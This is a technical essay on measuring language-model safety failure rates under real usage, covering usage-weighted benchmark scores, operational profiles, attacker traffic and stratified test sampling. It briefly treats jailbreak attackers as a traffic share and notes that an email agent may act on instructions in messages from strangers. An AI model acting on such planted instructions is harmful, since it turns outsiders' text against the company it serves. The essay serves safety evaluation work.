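The figures that Yu and colleagues combined from AIR-Bench and WildChat show both errors in a single model. Sexual content accounts for 86% of the WildChat queries in their four harmful categories. Weighting each category by its share of these queries raises Claude 3 Opus's failure rate from the 14.9% given earlier to 28.9%, so equal weighting understates the model's failure rate on harmful requests by almost half. Equal weighting understates the rate for 19 of the 20 models in their data, though only by a tiny amount for one of them. The exception is DBRX Instruct, whose rate is 69% with equal weights and 64% with usage weights.

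Claude 3 Opus's failures come to only 2.0% of *all* queries, though, so the equally weighted rate of 14.9% is more than seven times too high. This calculation assumes that the other 93% of queries, which fall outside the four categories, lead to no failures of this kind. Whether equal weights understate a model's failure rate can therefore depend on whether the rate is per harmful request or per query.

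*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) explicitly extrapolates from a balanced test to a deployed service. The test has about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 AIR-Bench risk categories, and Broadwater sampled 100 replies to each at the lowest randomness setting. Google's small Gemma 3N E4B model gave harmful replies 5.36% of the time. Broadwater multiplies this rate by the number of queries a service receives and gets 5,361 incidents per 100,000 queries, compared with 1,262 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

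Those numbers would be right for a service whose users send only these 90 prompts, all equally often. If 1% of queries resemble the test prompts and the rest never get a harmful reply, Gemma's figure falls from 5,361 to 54. Broadwater calls the multiplication a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed operating conditions, but the mix of queries probably matters far more here than independence. Taking 100 samples per prompt gives a precise estimate of h for each prompt but does not change the covariance.

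In the same experiment, GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies, a rate that may hold in real use. If the gibberish came from something unrelated to the topic, such as a fault in the software running the model, ordinary queries would produce it about as often. The covariance would then be close to zero, and about 6,100 gibberish replies per 100,000 queries would be a reasonable forecast. The surest way to find out is to compare a forecast with rates measured in production, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does for OpenAI's models.

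### Bounding the rate after a clean test

In the earlier example based on Kaur's argument, the region where the system fails has a weight of 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. A test with no failures proves nothing there, because a failure rate too small for the test to detect is multiplied by 9,900 in use.

This suggests what kind of assumption would help. If no weight is larger than some number w_max, replacing every weight with w_max can only increase the sum, since h is never negative:

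failure rate in use = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · h(x) ≤ w_max · Σ Q(x) · h(x)

Multiplying any upper bound on the average of h over the test distribution by w_max therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate in use. For example, Kaur calculates that if a system has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the average over Q is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. With the largest weight from the table, 4.5, the bound in use is 2.6%. About 116 prompts drawn from real use, with no failures, would give the same bound, so in this respect equal allocation wastes more than three-quarters of the test prompts. If w_max is above 174, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

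A tester can sometimes find w_max without knowing P. With 12 equally tested categories, no category can have a weight above 12, so 520 clean prompts would put the failure rate in use below about 7%, whichever categories users favor. This holds only if the 12 categories cover everything users send and the prompts within each are typical of it. A test of 12 hazards fails the first condition, because most messages involve no hazard. The second condition is harder to check. If 90% of a tax chatbot's users ask about the filing deadline, and the tax category of the test has one deadline question in 100, that question has a weight of 90 within its category.

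*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) objects more generally that writing down a distribution doesn't show that future users will follow it. The objection applies to w_max too, but a ceiling on each category's share is much easier to defend than an exact share.

If the weights are known, correcting for them works well. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that used 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset to bound the chance that a new session would show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The researchers made short sessions twice as likely to enter the test as long ones and corrected each result by its weight. Over 3,000 draws the bound held throughout in 98.0% of runs, compared with 97.3% without the distortion. The target was 95%. This was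 an easy case, because doubling the chance of short sessions can't push any weight above 2.

*CORA* (2026), a method for keeping AI agents that operate phone apps within a risk limit, includes a version with estimated weights. Each app's weight is its share of actual use divided by its share of the data used to set the limit. The method then adds one imaginary failure with the largest allowed weight, to be on the safe side:

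(total weight of failures + w_max) / (total weight of all cases + w_max) ≤ the risk limit

In this method, the designers choose the cap w_max, so it may be lower than the true maximum. If an app is 50 times as common in use as in the data and the cap is 10, each failure in that app counts for a fifth of what it should. *CORA* therefore does not claim that the weighted version keeps the original guarantee without further assumptions.

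Weights by category also can't correct for changes within categories. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests both this kind of change and a change in the mix of requests, using systems that answer some requests and decline the rest. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of the answers given were correct. Exact reweighting brought this back to 93.5%, though the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. When the mix stayed the same but the right answers changed, the weights were all 1, so reweighting had no effect and only fresh labelled data helped. For a chatbot, the equivalent is an influx of users who ask about the same topics in wordings that weren't in the test.

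### How different benchmark prompts are from real messages

Nobody can calculate w for each prompt in a public benchmark, because almost no user will ever send that exact text. Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with LMSYS-Chat-1M is a rougher check on whether the assumption linking P to Q is plausible. The similarity scores given earlier are weaker evidence than they seem, even though they were more than three times as high among the benchmark prompts as between those prompts and the real messages. Almost all the benchmark prompts ask for something harmful, so they are bound to be alike, while chat messages are so varied that they may resemble one another as little as they resemble the benchmark prompts. A fairer test would compare the benchmark prompts' similarity to real messages with the real messages' similarity to one another. Kaur also removed duplicate messages, so the sample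 of real messages is not quite a draw from P.

Kaur measures the distance between whole collections of prompts by treating each prompt as a point, with similar prompts close together, and calculating how far the points of one collection would have to move to turn it into another. The benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real messages. So two benchmarks built for much the same purpose differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary chat. Similar scores on both are therefore no evidence that either score holds in real use.

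None of these measurements gives the error itself, which depends on h as well. Prompts that look nothing like users' messages could have the same failure rate, and a single changed word might turn a safe prompt into a dangerous one. They also leave out deliberate attacks. If a share *a* of messages are attacks, then

failure rate in use = (1 − a) · rate on ordinary messages + a · rate on attacks

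Suppose 1% of messages are attacks and 20% of those succeed, while 0.1% of ordinary messages lead to a failure. Attacks then cause two-thirds of all failures, and a sample of only ordinary messages would miss all of those. A benchmark of harmful prompts might estimate the 20% rate quite well, but that rate is far higher than the overall failure rate of about 0.3%.

### Experiments with other weights

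In 2024, Ailem and colleagues applied their 100,000 random sets of weights to four benchmarks: ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a scene), CommonsenseQA (common sense) and CNN/Daily Mail (summarising news stories). The shifts of up to 3% mentioned earlier were on the summaries, and those of up to 10% were on the other three. On ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings, while on the summaries the order of the models hardly ever changed.

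The covariance formula shows that these numbers depend almost entirely on the number of prompts. Random weights are unrelated to failures, so their covariance with h differs from zero only by chance. For a model that gets 80% of ANLI's 1,200 questions right, the reweighted scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 scores should be about ten points apart. With 100 times as many questions, they would be about one point apart. Scores for summaries presumably vary less from item to item than right-or-wrong answers, which would explain the 3%. The experiment therefore mostly measures sampling noise, and the error from real usage weights could exceed 10%.

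Real usage weights don't average out like this, because traffic raises or lowers the weight of whole groups of similar prompts at once. Ailem and colleagues also found such groups, with models tending to succeed and fail on the same sets of prompts more than they would by chance. The researchers grouped the prompts by these patterns and tried three alternatives to equal weights, none of them based on real usage either. They kept only the most typical prompt in each group, gave more weight to prompts close to the typical one, or gave more weight to those far from it. Some models moved five places in the ranking, on benchmarks with between 8 and 14 models.

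More recent studies reweight groups directly. *BenchScope* (2026) applies 10,000 random sets of weights to six whole benchmarks rather than to single prompts. The model in first place changed 12% of the time when the weights were close to equal, 19% when they varied moderately and 63% when they varied widely. *BenchScope* also reports that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. Removing one benchmark that was nearly redundant with another dropped the leader to fourth place.

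*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. The paper sorted the prompts into 53 mid-level categories and compared each category's ranking of models with the overall ranking. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from over 0.93 for subjects such as home maintenance to 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

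LMArena counts every vote equally, so its overall ranking reflects what its own visitors send, including 205 near-identical questions about how many r's are in "strawberry". A company with different users would need different weights, and Jung and colleagues built an interface for choosing them.

Changing the weights sometimes has little effect on a ranking. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks for AI agents, compares its main weighting with four others, including a plain average over all tasks. The model Kimi K3 came first under all five, and only the middle of the ranking and the edge of the top ten shifted. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), however, changing the weights of two types of task changed which search method came first, even though every individual result stayed the same.

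All of these studies concern rankings or scores for ability. Rankings are less sensitive to a change in weights, because the change often moves every model's score in the same direction. But even a model that ranks first under every weighting can have a failure rate in use many times higher or lower than its failure rate on the test.

### Bishop's "fair" test profile

The strongest argument for even coverage comes from research on conventional software. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) found that after a suitably balanced test, one kind of reliability estimate stays the same even if people start using the program differently.

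He starts from a worst-case bound. Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, and developers fix it as soon as it shows up. The chance that it survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next run is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ, the same term as in Frankl and colleagues' formula when tests and use have the same distribution. This chance is small when λ is large, because testers soon find the fault, and when λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is highest when λ is 1/(T + 1), and even then it is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With N faults, the failure probability after testing is therefore less than N/(eT). For example, 12 faults and 10,000 tests give a bound of 0.044%.

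Bishop then changes the use. He divides the program into segments, blocks of code that run as a unit, and assumes that a fault fails in proportion to how often its segment runs. If tests run segment j at a rate q(j), and users run it at a rate q′(j), the bound for a fault there grows by a factor of q′(j)/q(j). This is the weight w again, applied to code instead of prompts. Averaging over all the lines of code where a fault might be gives the factor for the whole program:

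S = Σ (segment's share of the lines) · q′(j) / q(j)

He illustrates this with a program that has a shared opening segment followed by one of two branches, each ten lines long:

| Segment | Tested 50/50, used 99/1 | Tested 99/1, used 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| Branch 2 | 0.02 | 50 |
| **Factor for the whole program** | **1** | **17.2** |

After the balanced test, the bound does not get much worse even if use changes drastically. After the 99-to-1 test, it becomes 17 times worse, because the test barely covered Branch 2, which now receives half the traffic. A "fair" test runs alternative branches in proportion to the amount of code in each, so that the tests are distributed in the same way as the possible faults. The weights then average 1 over both the faults and the tests, however users behave.

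The bound that stays constant is an average over the places where faults might be, but the failure rate itself can change. If the program's only fault is in Branch 1, its failure rate nearly doubles when that branch goes from 50% to 99% of use.

Bishop tried the theory on a nuclear reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults. When he tested it with all input values equally likely, switching to either of two other distributions multiplied the bound by 1.21 at most. When he tested it mainly with values from the middle of the range, switching to extreme values multiplied the bound by 346. The measured failure rates stayed within the rescaled bounds. Making extreme values slightly more likely than the rest reduced the largest possible factor from 6.6 to 5.0, so completely even inputs weren't the best choice either.

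For language models, most of the assumptions behind this result fail. A language model has no branches in Bishop's sense. Different prompts run largely the same code, so his formula would give a factor of about 1 for any change of use, however much the failure rate rose. One could replace segments with categories of prompts, but then other problems appear:

- Bishop assumes that each fault sits in one segment, while a single jailbreak may work in every category. He argues that faults spread over many segments would do little harm to his estimate, so this is probably the least serious problem.
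- He assumes that failures grow in proportion to a segment's use. For a category of prompts this requires new users to word their requests much as the testers did.
- He assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. Categories have no length in lines, so giving each the same number of prompts amounts to guessing that failures are equally likely in all of them.
- He assumes that developers fix every failure at once without affecting other faults. As with Frankl and colleagues' model, retraining breaks this assumption, and a benchmark that only reports a score fixes nothing.

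The assumption about repairs most limits where the bound applies. The bound shrinks with more tests only because each failure found leads to a fix, so running a fair test on a finished model and publishing the score gives no protection.

Even for conventional software, Bishop thought it undesirable to replace realistic tests with nearly fair ones, partly because loops and linked decisions usually make a perfectly fair test impossible. He recommended adding tests for the least-used code and monitoring how use changes after release. Chatbot developers can do the same with categories of prompts by writing extra prompts for rare categories that could suddenly become common and recalculating the weights whenever users' habits change.

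## Estimating what users actually send

Every weight w has P in its numerator, so correcting an equally weighted score requires knowing how often each kind of request arrives. Telephone engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) tells testers to choose test cases in proportion to the frequencies in a program's operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to find those frequencies.

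### Musa's five steps

Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, teach the method with a product called Fone Follower, which forwards a subscriber's calls to wherever the subscriber happens to be. The steps are:

1. Identify everyone and everything that can start an operation. For Fone Follower that means subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network and the service itself, which checks its own database.
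2. List the operations that each of them can start. An operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it ends, such as forwarding a fax.
3. Ask at least one expert on each group to look for gaps in the list, which usually has between 20 and several hundred entries.
4. Find out how often each operation occurs.
5. Divide each of these rates by their total, so that the results add up to 1.

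Fax calls make up an estimated 17% of operations, and recovery from a hardware failure one in a million. If the team allots 500 test cases in proportion, fax calls get 85 and hardware recovery gets none, even though a telephone service that can't recover is useless to everyone. Musa and Williams therefore give each operation at least one test, and critical operations more. They allow the whole system 100 failures per million calls but hardware recovery only 0.025, a limit 4,000 times stricter. Multiplying hardware recovery's proportional share by 4,000 gives 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 tests.

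Those two tests don't make hardware failures more common. A tester who wants a failure rate has to record both how often each operation occurs and how many tests it got.

In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on the website StickyMinds, Musa goes back to equal weights within an operation, telling testers to pick among its variants with equal probability. That may do little harm when the variants are phone numbers, but in a chatbot one question can make up most of a category, as the question about the filing deadline does for the tax chatbot.

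### The same steps for chatbots and agents

The table shows the procedure applied to the tax chatbot and to an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) that handles a company's email.

| Step | Tax chatbot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | Taxpayers, accountants, other programs that call the chatbot | Employees, scheduled jobs, anyone who emails the company |
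| Tasks | Explain a deadline, check a deduction, read an uploaded form | Draft a reply, book a meeting, pay an invoice |
| Conditions | Language, user's expertise, earlier messages | Tools available, whether an action can be undone |
| Where frequencies come from | Logged messages | Logged tasks, with the tools used in each |
| Rare critical uses | Questions about hiding income | Payments to new accounts, mass deletion |

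The first row is easy to get wrong for agents. A stranger who emails the company has no account with the agent, but the agent reads the email and may act on instructions in it. A survey of employees would miss this person.

Conditions are the hardest row to fill in. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists intents, languages, expertise, histories, document types and retrieval conditions (what the system can look up) among the things a profile may have to cover. Fifty tasks, ten languages, four document types and three conversation lengths make 6,000 combinations, so a log of 100,000 messages has an average of about 17 for each combination and probably none for many. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies operational profiles to teams of agents, divides inputs by features that predict difficulty. This seems the right rule for safety too,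 so a condition that doesn't change h can stay out of the profile.

When the log is small, the same paper uses a statistical method called the imprecise Dirichlet model to estimate each share as a range instead of a single number. If m of M logged inputs fall in a category, the category's expected share is between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight of the tester's prior opinion, measured in imaginary observations. With s = 2 and 1,000 messages, a category that never appeared gets a range from zero to 0.2%. This range reflects the uncertainty better than an estimate of zero, which would exclude the category from the failure rate.

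### Messages, conversations, tasks or users

Musa could count telephone calls. A chatbot's developer can count messages, conversations or users, and the failure rate depends on the choice. Suppose the tax chatbot has 90 occasional users, each with one conversation of two messages, and ten heavy users, each with nine conversations of ten messages:

| | Occasional users | Heavy users | Total | Share with a bad reply |
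|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 180 | 900 | 1,080 | |
| … with a bad reply | 9 | 27 | 36 | 3.3% |
| Conversations | 90 | 90 | 180 | |
| … with a bad reply | 9 | 18 | 27 | 15% |
| Users | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| … with a bad reply | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19% |

All three percentages are correct. The first is useful for forecasting how many bad replies the system will produce, and the last for estimating how many customers it will mislead.

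Even if everyone agrees to count bad replies per message, the measured rate depends on whether testers draw messages, conversations or users at random. Occasional users get a bad reply to 5% of their messages and heavy users to 3%. A tester who draws messages at random gets 3.3%. A tester who draws a conversation at random and then one message from it gets 4%, because half the conversations belong to occasional users. A tester who draws a user first gets 4.8%.

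OpenAI has used two of these methods. Its 2025 study of ChatGPT use sampled conversations and then took one message from each. Its later statistics sample messages directly, which changed some of the reported shares, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. Sampling messages directly gives more weight to topics that people discuss at length and less to short exchanges. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of Australian conversations in WildChat, greetings and small talk averaged 1.05 turns per conversation and translation averaged 1.35, while topics that needed repeated clarification ran longer.

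Heavy users can dominate either kind of sample. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The mean was 162 conversations per participant, but the median was only 60.

For an agent, the task is usually the best unit, since one wrong action can spoil the whole task. If each action has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a 50-action task has a 4.9% chance of at least one mistake, so the same agent could be described as failing once per thousand actions or about once per twenty tasks.

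### Where the frequencies come from

Musa recommends looking first at logs and data from earlier releases, then at business plans, because a company seldom approves a product without estimating how people will use it. He notes that engineers often don't know how much usage data the business side already has. The options for an AI system are similar, and each leaves somebody out:

| Source | What it offers | Who or what is missing |
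|---|---|---|
| The developer's own logs | What users of the current product send | People who opted out, deleted chats, future users |
| A limited release | First evidence about a new product | Late adopters, habits that take months to form, most attackers |
| Public chat collections | Full conversations that anyone can study | Business customers, most users of the mainstream apps |
| Published usage studies | Shares of broad topics among very many users | Business accounts, minors, banned users |
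| Expert guesses | Uses that no log covers yet | Whatever nobody finds worth mentioning |

Logs are the best of these, but they are incomplete. OpenAI's published samples leave out users who opted out of model training, users who say they are under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts the company deactivated or banned. The banned accounts are probably the most important omission for a safety tester, because some of them will have been banned for the requests the tester wants to count. A developer may be able to include more of this material in its internal work, if its privacy promises allow it.

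Published studies cover common uses well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the statistics to September 2026. It covers only plans that individuals manage and excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

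The same statistics are much less reliable for rare uses. The first version of the data drew on 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI added random noise to protect privacy and rounded shares to three decimal places. Even without the noise, a published share of 0.001 (0.1%) could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and any share below 0.05% is rounded to zero. The topics also don't correspond to hazard categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that "practical guidance" doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice.

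Automated labelling adds an error that is worst for rare categories. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* warns that classifiers make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations. Suppose 0.1% of messages concern weapons, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everything else. The measured share will be 1.09%, about eleven times too high. The tester can subtract the false alarms if someone has measured their rate by hand. But if the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is 1.05%, the corrected share will still be too high by about half.

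WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain roughly a million actual conversations. Their users chose to go to an unusual interface, which, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note, skews both collections towards technical users. The 5.93% share of sexual content that Yu and colleagues took from WildChat may therefore be very different from the share among a company's own customers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided this problem by paying people to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and they found local uses that aren't visible in OpenAI's topics, such as Urdu–English translation in Pakistan. But their donors were freelancers on the crowdsourcing site Clickworker, two-thirds of them men, and people with something to hide presumably weren't willing to hand over their chats.

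A limited release provides evidence about the actual product, but that evidence comes from unusual users at an early stage. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that about 80% of ChatGPT's early adopters were men, a gap that had closed by June 2025. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people began with a narrow set of uses and gradually brought up sensitive topics such as health and mental health, so a trial of a few weeks would probably undercount those topics.

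Guesses are a last resort, and experts seem to overestimate how common the uses that people discuss in public are. The newsletter post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* reports that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, much less than its author had expected. It also discusses a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, although self-expression is a small share of use in ChatGPT's own data. The ranking was based on posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people write about what they find interesting.

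When engineers have to guess, Musa and Williams suggest the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They also let engineers group the rarest operations and give each the same probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends equal weighting beyond rare operations. It had no usage data, so it treated tasks as equally likely and weighted broader areas by the size of their benchmark datasets. The paper acknowledges that this only simulates a profile. The number of benchmark questions on a subject does not show how often users raise it.

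### Why last year's profile goes out of date

A profile describes only the period its data comes from. If the tax chatbot's log covers the weeks before the filing deadline, 900 of its 1,000 messages ask about the deadline and the failure rate is 1.75%, as calculated earlier. If those questions drop to 100 afterwards and the other 100 messages stay the same, the failure rate rises to 4.75%, although the expected number of failures falls from 17.5 to 9.5. A monitoring team that watched only the rate would think the system had got worse.

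Other changes are permanent. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. New tools also bring new requests. eDiscovery Today reports that multimedia use rose to 7% after OpenAI released new image tools in 2025. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants, the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth over three years. The share also rose within individual users' conversations, so new kinds of customers can't fully explain the increase.

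A more capable model also changes what people ask. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes growing activity among existing users partly to improved models and partly to people discovering new uses. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate on hard questions, from 40% to 20%, and users respond by raising the share of hard questions from 5% to 15%. Failures on hard questions then rise from 2% of messages to 3%, whereas a forecast based on the old log would have them fall to 1%. Users may still be better off, since good answers to hard questions rise from 3% of messages to 12%.

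Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, replace the fixed distribution of questions, P(x), with one that depends on the model, P(x | model), because people give a model the tasks they believe it can do. One model *dominates* another if it gets right every question that the other gets right. Under any fixed P, the dominating model does at least as well. But Vafa and colleagues prove that when people choose the questions, for any such pair in which neither model is always right or always wrong, some pattern of choices makes the dominating model do worse in use.

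In their example, both models can do arithmetic, and the better one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model see its limits and ask it only arithmetic, so it never fails. Users of the better model conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask about arithmetic and each kind of calculus equally often, the model fails a third of the time.

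To see how people form such beliefs, the researchers collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used its predictions to score how well people's beliefs would match the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4 scored best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right (0.569, against 0.528 for the runner-up). It scored worst for users who require a 99% chance (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model, the much weaker Alpaca).

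The proof is solid, but the experiment is weaker evidence. The scores at 99% are all within 0.013 of one another and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The participants didn't use a model themselves, and they based each revised estimate on a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds. The study doesn't show how often better models do worse in practice, but it does give developers a good reason to recheck the profile after every major model change.

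### Attackers as a separate part of the mixture

Musa and Ackerman treat inputs as random draws, some more frequent than others. This works for ordinary users, who don't know which of their questions will make the system fail. But attackers pick prompts because they cause failures, and switch to new ones when those stop working. A tester should therefore give attackers their own entry in the profile, with the traffic share *a* and the separate failure rate from the earlier formula.

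Both numbers depend on the defences. Suppose each attacker tries up to ten times and stops after the first success. If one attempt in five works, the average attacker sends about 4.5 messages and 89% eventually succeed. If the developer then blocks the most popular jailbreak and the success rate falls to one attempt in fifty, the average attacker sends about 9.1 messages and 18% succeed. Failures per attack message fall by a factor of ten, but the number of successful attackers falls only by a factor of about five. Attack traffic also doubles, so a forecast that kept the old value of *a* would get the total wrong.

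Even that assumes that attackers keep using the same methods. If one of them finds and shares a new jailbreak, the success rate may return to one in five within days. It makes more sense to give a range for *a*, and to estimate the failure rate from new attempts against the current defences rather than from an average of last year's attacks. The logs are also likely to omit some attackers, particularly if the developer removes banned accounts before the count.

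### What happens when the profile is wrong

Musa argues in the StickyMinds article that even a profile with errors is far better than none. Studies of conventional software have had mixed results on how much such errors affect reliability estimates. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, generated random graphs to stand in for programs, put errors into their operational profiles and calculated reliability with four standard models. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) used a real system whose faults they knew in advance and found that errors in the profile didn't affect the estimates heavily, though this depended strongly on how thoroughly the system had been tested.

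Both studies examine models that extrapolate from the failures seen during debugging. A weighted average of failure rates is simpler, because an error in the shares has an exactly proportional effect:

change in the rate = change in share × (h of the category that grows − h of the category that shrinks)

System X in the five-category example has an estimated failure rate in use of 0.11%. Category D makes up 0.9% of use, and X fails there 5% of the time. If D's true share is twice as large, at the expense of category A, X's failure rate rises by 0.9% × (5% − 0.01%), or about 0.045 percentage points, to about 0.155%. An error of less than one percentage point in the usage profile would therefore make the true rate about two-fifths higher than the estimate. For system Y, which never fails in category D, the same error would change the rate only from 1.83% to 1.81%.

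Musa's shortcut of giving rare operations the same probability can cause a larger error. Categories D and E together make up 1% of use. If a tester knows only this total and assigns 0.5% to each, category E, where X fails 20% of the time, counts five times as much as it should, and X's estimated failure rate becomes 0.17%. The shortcut is safe only if the rare operations fail about equally often.

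The mix of prompts can matter just as much within a single ability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's prompts resembled the first test and 20% resembled the second, the user would see a failure rate of about 16%. With those shares reversed, the rate would be about 38%.

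Chance errors in the shares are fairly easy to reduce by labeling more messages. If someone correctly labels 10,000 random messages, and the failure rate in each category is known, system X's estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.008 points. Labeling a million messages would reduce it to about 0.0008. But if half of category E's messages come from accounts that the developer has removed from the log, the estimate will be about 0.01 points too low no matter how many messages someone labels.

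## Sampling and weighting the test prompts

A tester who knows how often users send each kind of request must still decide, separately, which prompts to run and how much each result should count. Suppose a tester runs 2,000 prompts in each of the five categories from the earlier example, and system X fails on 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% of them. The plain average of these rates is 5.2%, while the average weighted by share of use is 0.11%, even though both come from the same prompts and verdicts. For this system, running the same number of prompts in each category is better than sampling in proportion to use, but the results should still be weighted by share of use.

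Yu and colleagues suggest a remedy for each decision. Benchmark developers could sample prompts in proportion to real use, or keep their prompts and report usage-weighted failure rates next to the raw ones. The second takes less work because it needs no new tests.

If each category is weighted by its correct share of real use, a bad choice of how many prompts to run per category only makes the estimated failure rate less precise. Wrong weights bias the estimate, and running more prompts won't fix that.

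### A random draw from the log

The simplest design is to pick n interactions from the log, each with the same chance, and count the failures. If r is the failure rate in use, then

estimate = failures / n

variance = r · (1 − r) / n

For system X and 10,000 interactions, the variance is 0.0011 × 0.9989 / 10,000, or about 0.00000011. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.033 percentage points, so the tester expects about 11 failures, give or take three.

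This design needs no categories or usage shares, but the prompts must be drawn at random, and many test sets built from real logs aren't. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, describes several. WildBench contains 1,024 challenging tasks picked from over a million chat logs, and Arena-Hard's pipeline also selects hard prompts. RealClawBench tries to preserve the mix of its source, but it includes only tasks that can be checked automatically. K-Bench also keeps tasks that can't be, and uses judges for scoring. If the judges are accurate, this is better for estimating the failure rate in real use, because systems may well fail at a different rate on tasks that are hard to check.

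### Dividing the prompts into strata

The alternative is to divide the prompts into strata, which are non-overlapping groups, and draw separately from each. Let P(k) be stratum k's share of use, n(k) the number of prompts the tester draws from it, and ĥ(k) the fraction of those that fail. Then

estimate = Σ P(k) · ĥ(k)

variance = Σ P(k)² · σ(k)² / n(k)

Here σ(k) is the standard deviation of a single result in the stratum. A result is either a failure or not, so σ(k)² is h(k) · (1 − h(k)), where h(k) is the stratum's true failure rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the estimate is unbiased however the tester divides the prompts among the strata, provided that each stratum gets at least one prompt and the draw within it is random. This is because each ĥ(k) is right on average, so their weighted sum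 is too.

Under *proportional allocation*, each stratum gets prompts in proportion to its share of use, n(k) = P(k) · n. The variance is then Σ P(k) · σ(k)² / n. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) repeats the textbook result that this beats a simple random draw. It lowers the variance by Σ P(k) · (h(k) − r)² / n, the part that comes from differences between strata. For system X, that is only 6% of the total. Most of the uncertainty about rare failures comes from which prompts fail within a stratum, and proportional allocation doesn't reduce that.

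The improvement can be much larger if the strata separate failures from successes well. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by how likely an image classifier was to get them right. This matched the precision of a random draw with about a tenth of the labels on one dataset and about a fifth on another, but saved no labels on a third dataset. They also tested a second use of such predictions, which would suit a developer with an automatic judge that is inexpensive to run. The tester averages the predicted failures over the whole log, then corrects for the average prediction error, measured on a random sample that people have checked. Poor predictions make this estimate less precise but don't bias it.

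### The designs compared

With equal allocation, every stratum gets n/5 prompts, and the tester uses the shares only when averaging. The third design in the tables is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. It gives each stratum prompts in proportion to its share times its standard deviation, P(k) · σ(k). The variance is then (Σ P(k) · σ(k))² / n. The first table shows the sums for system X.

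| Category | P | σ | P · σ² (millionths) | P² · σ² (millionths) | P · σ (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.010 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 9,000 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.032 | 59.9 | 3.6 | 1,896 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.099 | 297.0 | 8.9 | 2,985 |
| D | 0.009 | 0.218 | 427.5 | 3.8 | 1,961 |
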